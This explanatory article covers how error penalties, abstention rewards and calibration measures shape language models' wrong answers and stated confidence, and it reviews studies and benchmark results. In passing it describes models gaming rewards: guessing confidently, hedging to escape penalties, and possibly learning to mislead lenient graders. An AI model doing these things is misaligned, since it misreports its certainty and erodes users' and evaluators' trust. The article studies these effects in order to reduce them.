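# How abstention rewards and calibration penalties change wrong answers, coverage and calibration error in language-model question answering

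## What are calibration error, abstention and a confident wrong answer?

Calibration and abstention affect how far a reader can trust a language model's answer. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model abstains when it declines to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". Researchers study both because language models produce fluent, specific but false statements, called hallucinations, that often look the same as correct ones.

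Developers can train a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, or to report calibrated confidence. An abstention reward scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer and below a correct one. A calibration reward depends on both whether the answer is right and the confidence that the model writes next to it. A model can have one property without the other. It may decline the questions it would have got wrong but overstate its confidence in the answers it gives, or it may report accurate probabilities but answer every question. Distinguishing these cases requires several measures.

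### Three outcomes and the rates built on them

A model can answer a question with one right answer correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the share of each outcome for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, with 24% right, but it got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%.

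Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers. Selective accuracy is the share of answered questions that it answers correctly. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) treats selective accuracy as the precision of the decision to answer, because a model that answers is in effect predicting that it knows the answer. The wrong-answer rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, including those the model abstains on. It equals coverage × (1 − selective accuracy).

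The definition of "hallucination rate" is less settled, because researchers divide wrong answers by different totals. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses the term for wrong answers divided by all questions, and separately reports wrong answers divided by answered questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. OpenAI's figures under each convention are as follows.

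| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Selective accuracy | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions (wrong-answer rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong ÷ answered questions | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The choice of measure can change how two models compare. Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 81% and accuracy of 39% for GPT-5 (high), against 26% and 16% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives wrong-answer rates of about 49% and 22%. If we ignore partly correct answers, the selective accuracies are about 44% and 42%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer questions, but its answers were no more reliable.

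Any single score over all questions must also assign a value to abstentions. As *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out, accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, hallucination rate treats it like a right one, and accuracy minus hallucination rate puts it halfway between. Jackson and colleagues rank models by the last kind of score, correct answers minus wrong ones, and note that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 they tested.

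A fall in the wrong-answer rate is weak evidence of better judgement, because a model can lower the rate by withholding answers at random. If o4-mini had withheld half of its answers this way, its wrong-answer rate would have dropped from 75% to about 38%, but its selective accuracy (its accuracy on the questions it answered) would have stayed at 24%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* addresses this problem by comparing methods at equal coverage. Where each answer has a confidence score, an evaluator can raise the threshold for answering and plot the error among the remaining answers against coverage. The area under this risk–coverage curve (AURC) is lower when the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence answers, because raising the threshold removes those answers first.

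### Where a confidence number comes from

Stated confidence is a probability of being right, such as "80%", that the model generates as text next to its answer. Token probability comes from the probability the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean over the tokens instead. A third source of confidence is agreement between samples, where the evaluator draws several answers to the same question and takes the share that match the one under test. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses ten samples. In a hybrid method called P(True), the evaluator shows the model its own proposed answer and reads off the model's probability for the token "True".

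These numbers can differ for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) studied answers from five open models on four datasets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. This change reversed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better calibrated in 8 of the 20 model–dataset pairs. A claim that one is better calibrated than the other therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt used to measure token probability.

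Agreement between samples is not clearly a better predictor of correctness either. On 50 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement among gpt-4.1-mini's answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence gave the better risk–coverage curve, and with so few questions, all the differences were within the wide error margins. On competition mathematics, stated confidence was close to useless because the evaluators could extract a value in only 3 of 50 cases, and the values varied little from their average of 0.92.

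Stated confidence matters most when discussing training, because a calibration reward acts on it directly. It is also what people see. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe that users and downstream software receive the generated text but cannot access the model's internal probabilities. They also checked the public technical reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

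### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, N is the number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence within the bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at a stated confidence of 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 22 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 42/60 = 0.70, a gap of 0.20. In the second it is 22/40 = 0.55, a gap of 0.05. The result is

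ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Both gaps here reflect overconfidence, but the formula takes absolute values, so a model that was underconfident by the same amounts would also score 0.14. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin and shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

The confident-wrong rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly at or above a given confidence level. In the example, 18 of the 60 answers at 0.9 confidence were wrong, so the rate at that level is 18% of the 100 questions. At the 0.6 level it is 36%, because every error counts. The rate is therefore meaningful only when reported with its confidence level. It can also fall to zero while calibration error remains. If the model had abstained on those 18 questions, the rate at 0.9 would have been zero, but the remaining 42 answers at that level would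 still have added to ECE because they were all correct and therefore underconfident.

### What a low ECE leaves open

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore report two further measures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all leaves it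 unchanged, even if calibration gets much worse.

The second is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one.

The rows below show how the three measures can diverge when the 100 answers from the example stay the same and only their confidence changes.

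| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.14 | 0.250 | 0.58 |
| 0.64 (the overall accuracy) for all | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 for the 60, 0.55 for the 40 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.58 |

The second and third rows have the same perfect ECE, although only the third has any information about individual answers. The first and third rows have the same AUROC, although the first is badly overconfident. The Brier score ranks the third row best, but it also ranks the uninformative second row above the first. The score equals a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, plus a penalty for the squared gap between confidence and accuracy (reliability), minus a credit for how widely the accuracy of the different confidence groups spreads around the average (resolution). The first row ranks below the second because its penalty is 0.025 and its credit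 only 0.005.

Real models produce results close to the second row. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence signals on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After recalibration, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, lower than the 0.050 of a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations). Its ECE was low because it stayed near the average accuracy, and in 9 of the 10 test conditions it never rose above 0.50. But its resolution was lower than the probe's (0.032 against 0.052), and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.152).

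Other calibration measures already in use have the same problem. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under these measures, a forecaster who always predicts the average frequency has an expected error no higher than that of a forecaster who reports the true probability of each case. This is because the honest forecaster's predictions are spread over many values, and at each value chance produces a small gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency.

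A confidence score can also have high AUROC but poor calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a question set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Of the confidence scores they compared, the average token probability of the model's answers had the highest AUROC, 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. A threshold on that score would separate correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the score would be misleading if read as a probability.

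A model's accuracy also affects its ECE, which matters for training studies. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. Its ECE is |a − q|, where a is its accuracy. Two models that always write 0.95 express doubt identically, but one that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.35 and one that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.15. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, the paper reports a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE. On questions that both models got right or both got wrong, the ranking often reversed. Training that raises accuracy can therefore lower ECE without teaching the model anything about its own errors. Abstention can also affect ECE, because it changes which answers enter the calculation. The cleanest check is a forced-answer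 evaluation, in which every model must answer every question.

### Bins and sample size

Estimating ECE from a finite test also introduces a bias, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at a confidence of 0.7. The expected number of right answers is 14, but chance moves the count by about 1.6 on average, a gap of about 0.08. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and a test made up of such bins gives an ECE near 0.08 for a model with no calibration error. With 200 answers in each bin, the figure falls to about 0.03.

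Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulations to measure the bias in binned estimates of calibration error. They simulated confidence scores like those of real image classifiers, with a known true calibration error, and compared that error with the binned estimate. For a perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 examples with 15 equal-width bins, the estimate was systematically well above zero. Bins with equal numbers of examples gave less bias than bins of equal width. In their detection experiments, fewer than 500 examples were enough to reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%, and detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000. They used a squared version of the error and no language models, so the exact thresholds may not carry over, but the cause of the bias is the same.

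Wide bins can understate calibration error because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. If half of the answers in a bin have confidence 0.62 and accuracy 0.72, and the other half have confidence 0.68 and accuracy 0.58, both averages are 0.65 and the bin adds nothing to the measured error. Using more bins can reveal these errors but leaves fewer answers in each bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

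Stated confidence makes ECE more sensitive to binning, because models favour a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that most values fall on two or three points such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move many answers at once. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. Large calibration errors are less sensitive to binning. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the ECE of LLaMA-3 on non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for every bin count from 10 to 25. Kim and Kang found that switching to another ECE estimator changed their comparison by at most 0.027, compared with 0.287 for a change of prompt. A drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.10 on a test of reasonable size will still appear under any sensible binning, but a difference between 0.05 and 0.04 may well disappear.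 In the 842-question comparison above, the lead of stated confidence over the probe shrank from 0.013 to 0.001 when the number of bins went from 15 to 10.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Most of the evidence comes from models trained with variants of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Verifiable" means that a program can check the answer, for instance by comparing it with a reference. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Training repeatedly samples several responses to a question, scores each one, and adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

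What counts as better depends on the advantage, which is the reward of a response relative to what the policy would ordinarily earn on that question. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), estimates this from the group of samples itself. It subtracts the group's average reward and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation, a step known as group normalisation:

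advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy produces eight responses to one question, and two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". Correctness-only training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other six about −0.58. The update therefore discourages the abstention as strongly as each wrong answer. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update.

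The advantage applies to the whole response, including any confidence the model wrote in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a reward as two functions of the stated confidence c, with f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one. In correctness-only training, f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0. A correct answer earns the same reward at a confidence of 0.5 as at 0.99, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any confidence, so the reward itself does not favor one stated confidence over another.

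Many training runs also include a term that keeps the policy near its starting point. This term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the current policy gives the response and the probability that a frozen reference model gives it. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The training objective is then the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the developer sets the coefficient β. A larger β preserves more of the model's original behaviour, including any habits of hedging or certainty. Damani and colleagues used no KL term and began from a base model, which has had no training to follow instructions.

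## What does a penalty for wrong answers tell a model to do?

Under correctness-only training, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. An error penalty makes guessing costly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is

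q − λ(1 − q).

Abstaining earns 0 for certain, so answering pays only when this expression is above zero, which rearranges to

q > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, t. With λ = 1, an error subtracts as much from the score as a correct answer adds, so the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With λ = 3, one error cancels three correct answers, and the threshold rises to 0.75. A developer who has chosen a threshold can calculate the penalty as λ = t/(1 − t).

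*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived this rule for pattern recognition systems that could "reject" an input, meaning decline to classify it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) states the rule as abstaining when the expected penalty for a prediction exceeds the penalty for rejecting. If the system knows the true probabilities, no other rule rejects fewer inputs for the same error rate.

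When λ = 0 the threshold is also 0, so any chance of being right makes guessing better than abstaining. OpenAI gives the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday and guesses "September 10". The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so on average it scores slightly higher than "I don't know". Any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice. Deterring errors on questions that the model usually gets right takes a much larger penalty. If it has an 80% chance of being right, answering has the higher expected score until the penalty reaches 4 points.

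In GRPO training, the rule works through the advantage. The earlier group of eight responses had two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". With λ = 1, the mean reward is −0.375, so the abstention's reward of 0 is above average. Its advantage is +0.44, up from −0.58 without the penalty, while each wrong answer gets −0.73 and each correct one +1.60. An abstention scores above the group average if and only if the share of correct answers among the attempts, here 2 of 7, is below t. In training, q is therefore in effect the rate at which the policy's own answers to that question are right.

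### Converting between reward scales

Some researchers give partial credit for abstaining instead of subtracting points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns a and a wrong answer earns 0, answering has an expected score of q and abstaining earns a. The threshold is therefore a, and the equivalent penalty is λ = a/(1 − a). Credit of 0.75 for abstaining sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for errors. For any three rewards in which a correct answer earns the most and a wrong one the least,

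t = (abstain − wrong) / (correct − wrong).

Two reward scales with the same threshold differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. Group normalisation removes both, so the standard form of GRPO computes the same advantages from rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0 as from rewards of 1, 0 and −3, if the reward has no other component. If GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, the second scale produces advantages four times as large.

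### Ten questions under four penalties

Suppose a model is asked ten questions, and its chances of answering them correctly are 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. An ideal model estimates these chances exactly and answers only the questions whose chances are above the threshold.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Questions answered | Expected correct | Expected wrong | Selective accuracy | Expected score |
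|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5.87 | 4.13 | 59% | 5.87 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.82 | 1.18 | 80% | 3.64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.52 | 0.48 | 88% | 2.08 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.87 | 0.13 | 94% | 0.70 |

Selective accuracy is higher than the threshold in every row. The threshold is the lowest confidence at which the model still answers, while selective accuracy is the average over all the answers it gives, so a threshold of 0.75 is not a target of 75% accuracy.

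Each further increase in the penalty removes more correct answers for every error it prevents. Raising λ from 0 to 1 removes 2.95 expected errors and 1.05 expected correct answers, while raising it from 3 to 9 removes 0.35 errors and 1.65 correct answers. In effect, λ is the number of correct answers the developer would give up to avoid one wrong answer. At λ = 9 the model withholds eight answers, of which an average of four would have been right.

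The penalty does not depend on the model's stated confidence. At λ = 1, the best choice between answering and abstaining depends only on whether the chance of being right is above or below 0.5. The model's expected score is 3.64 points whether it writes an accurate probability next to each of its six answers or writes 0.99 next to all of them, although writing 0.99 would overstate its accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

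### Stating the penalty in the question

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue, first in a 2025 OpenAI preprint and then in *Nature*, that ordinary benchmarks keep models at λ = 0. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real user chats on a 10-point scale. An "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing factual errors earns 5 or 6, so even an answer that is certain to contain errors can score higher than an abstention.

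These scores affect training because developers use them to choose data, algorithms and models. To show the effect, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple method for reducing errors to four frontier models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method for all four models, but with λ = 1 it improved every model's score. A smaller penalty would have been enough. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points and its errors by 30, so the method raises its score at any penalty above about a quarter of a point per wrong answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, the least favourable case, the threshold is about half a point.

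Researchers have long penalised errors when scoring tests, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the prompt states how errors and abstentions will be scored. It might state, for example, that an error loses 3 points or that abstaining earns 75% credit. They suggest thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to the four penalties in the table. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, the value in the *Nature* paper.) Many human exams have also told candidates how wrong answers would count, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

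Stating the penalty also lets one model do best at every penalty level. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to use the same policy whatever the penalty is. In the ten-question example, a model that always answers the six questions it is most likely to get right earns 3.64 points on average when λ = 1 but −5.80 when λ = 9. A model that answers only two does well at λ = 9, but when only accuracy counts it averages 1.87 correct answers, against 5.87 for a model that guesses. OpenAI's preprint therefore recommends adding stated penalties to mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a test of software repair. A separate hallucination benchmark would leave the other benchmarks still rewarding guesses.

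The preprint calls the goal behavioural calibration, which means that at every stated threshold, the model abstains if its chance of being right is below the threshold and answers otherwise. The model doesn't have to write a probability. An evaluator can check its behavioural calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

Behavioural calibration is much more demanding than obeying one fixed penalty. In the ten-question example, the model answers the question with a chance of 0.80 at a threshold of 0.75 and abstains at 0.9, which implies that its estimate lies between 0.75 and 0.9. A single penalty shows only whether the estimate is above or below one threshold, but with enough thresholds, the point at which the model stops answering would reveal its probability for each question.

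Kalai and colleagues don't accept calibration error as a substitute for this test. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have no calibration error, but users who ignore low-confidence warnings would still receive false answers.

### Setting the penalty and grading the answers

The λ in the threshold formula has to be chosen, and the choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an overestimate of an elevator's capacity could be dangerous. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, says that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either. Someone therefore has to decide how far a model should go between always answering and always abstaining.

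Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They argue that evaluators don't need to agree on the right value if it is stated in the question. Even an arbitrary or random confidence threshold allows objective grading, and testing several thresholds shows whether the model can adjust. This works for benchmarks but doesn't settle what a model should do in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a model needs some default. They also accept that a test with hidden, context-specific penalties could measure whether the model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, which a test with stated penalties can't.

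Partly correct answers are another difficulty, because the rule has scores only for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. OpenAI's preprint suggests treating a long response as wrong if it contains any falsehood, but adds that it would be natural to count degrees of error. Under the strict version, a biography with ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, has only about a 60% chance of counting as correct. At λ = 3 the model should therefore abstain, even though 9.5 of the claims would be right on average.

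A model could avoid this by leaving out doubtful claims or making them less specific, such as giving a birthday as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". The preprint allows for this by asking the model for the most useful response in which it has at least the required confidence. The three-outcome score doesn't specify how much a vaguer answer is worth, so the grader must decide. The preprint calls its own categories a "false trichotomy" but defends them as an improvement on grading answers only as right or wrong.

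Graders can also score hedged answers inconsistently. Suppose a grader counts "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1912" as correct when the year is right and as an abstention when it is wrong. The response then earns 1 or 0 but never −λ, so a model can escape the penalty by hedging every guess. The grader has to classify such a response the same way whether or not the year is right. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations should eventually handle phrases such as "I would guess", but they don't offer a scoring rule for them.

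Many benchmarks use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that these sometimes accept long but incorrect answers, even in mathematics. Such mistakes lower the effective threshold, the minimum chance of being right at which a model gains by answering. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers, a threshold of 0.75 falls to about 0.72. The drop is small at that error rate, but it grows if the model learns to mislead the grader.

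### The model's estimate of its own accuracy

This assumes that the model has a usable estimate of q. The model doesn't have to put the estimate into words, but its computation must distinguish questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of input, which gave better results in classifying remote-sensing images. A language model that is overconfident about one subject and underconfident about another might also need a different threshold for each.

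If a model has no information about which of the same ten questions are easier, only that it gets about 59% of them right, its best policy is to answer all of them or none. At λ = 1 it answers all ten and scores an expected 1.74 points, less than half of the ideal model's 3.64. Once λ passes about 1.4, abstaining on every question scores higher. No value of λ would lead the model to answer only the easier questions, because the penalty changes the incentive to use information about its errors but doesn't supply that information. In training, even a model with better information can end up abstaining on every question.

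Overconfidence does less damage if the model still ranks its answers correctly. Suppose it estimates a 0.80 chance of being right on each of the two questions where the true chances are 0.70 and 0.60. At λ = 3 it answers both, and its expected score falls from 2.08 to 1.28. If its estimates for its four best questions are above 0.80, the developer can make it withhold the two weaker answers by raising the penalty slightly above 4, which moves the threshold just past 0.80. But if the model is more confident in some of its wrong answers than in its right ones, a higher penalty would remove the right answers first.

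## How often are models trained for correct answers confidently wrong?

When errors carry no penalty, a model gains nothing by abstaining, so training on correctness alone should make abstention rarer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* on four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, including "I don't know", even though every prompt told the model to say this if it didn't know the answer.

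### Abstention after correctness-only training

Shi and colleagues then tested the models on questions that have no answer: 600 mathematical word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all aliens are located) and 246 competition problems with essential information removed or made ambiguous. Any substantive answer is an error, so the wrong-answer rate is the share of questions on which the model doesn't abstain.

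Abstention fell for every model on every test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards, so its wrong-answer rate rose from 70% to 92%. After training, the four models' abstention rates on the three tests ranged from 0% to 16%, and eight of the twelve were 1% or lower. Only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box counted as abstaining, so a response that pointed out the missing information but still put a number in the box counted as an error.

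The reward caused this drop only indirectly. It encouraged the models to attempt answerable problems, where a guess is sometimes right, and they kept guessing on questions where no guess could be right. The training set contained no unanswerable questions, and a guess on one would have earned 0, the same as an abstention. The error rate was already 70% before training, so correctness-only training worsened an existing weakness.

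To restore abstention, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, while its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, fell from 90% to 85%. It also abstained on 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, despite having trained only on mathematics. However, all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the experiment can't show whether the model had also begun to refuse factual questions it could have answered. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set.

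### Reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss of abstention in larger models. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer, while others leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. A language model judges whether each response abstains, and its judgments were 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

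Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It was lower even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training targets. Average abstention hardly changed with model size among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

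The 24% figure does not directly measure the effect of correctness-only reinforcement learning, because the developers of both models fine-tuned them on reasoning text written by other models. The Tülu 3 models provide a more direct test, since their developers released the weights after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses and then preference training raised abstention in most scenarios, though not on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, lowered abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding clear-cut correct answers distorts how a model handles uncertain questions, but they did not test this explanation by changing the reward.

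The models often had some sign that a question was unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning before giving definitive answers, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models recognise internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention without a significant increase in unnecessary refusals. Part of the problem is therefore how the models use the information they have, which an abstention reward could in principle change.

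Reasoning training doesn't always reduce abstention. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggests that the o1 models may have used their reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. This finding and AbstentionBench's could both be right, because the benchmarks test different abilities. SimpleQA's questions have answers, so it tests whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge, while AbstentionBench mostly tests whether a model notices a defect in the question.

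### Preference training and stated confidence

Preference training also affects confidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. According to *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models used with PPO favour high stated confidence regardless of response quality, and RLHF tends to make models overstate their confidence.

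Under correctness-only training, the rewards for correct and wrong answers, f(c) and g(c), don't depend on the stated confidence c. With a reward model biased toward high confidence, both rise with c, so the policy earns the most reward by stating very high confidence in every answer, including wrong ones.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tests two corrections. One adds explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data, and the other adjusts each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error and performed comparably to standard PPO, which supports the view that the reward was at least partly responsible for the overconfidence. The paper also cites earlier findings that RLHF concentrates token probabilities on fewer outputs and makes those probabilities overconfident too.

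In Tülu 3, by contrast, preference training mostly increased abstention. The two results are compatible because they come from different models, and abstention and stated confidence can change separately.

### Frontier models in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures how often leading models answer wrongly when they could abstain. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to an error penalty of λ = 1. Partly correct answers count as 0, like abstentions. Jackson and colleagues give the models no search or other tools, and tell them that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if confident.

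Only three of the 36 models in the November 2025 launch paper scored above 0. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 and answered 36% of the questions correctly, which means it got about 31% wrong. Jackson and colleagues had filtered the questions to be hard for frontier models, so error rates would probably be lower on everyday questions.

Scores have since risen considerably. The table below combines the launch results with later ones from Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate comes from Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*. For most models, the wrong-answer rate is accuracy minus the net score. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy and wrong-answer rate both follow from its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11%. Selective accuracy excludes partly correct answers.

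| Model | Benchmark version and date | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | v1, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 44% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1, March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 58% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | v1, March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 71% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | v1, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 61% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 74% | 43 |
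| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 76% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 93% | 54 |

The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that removed questions most models could answer. They are not directly comparable with the rows above.

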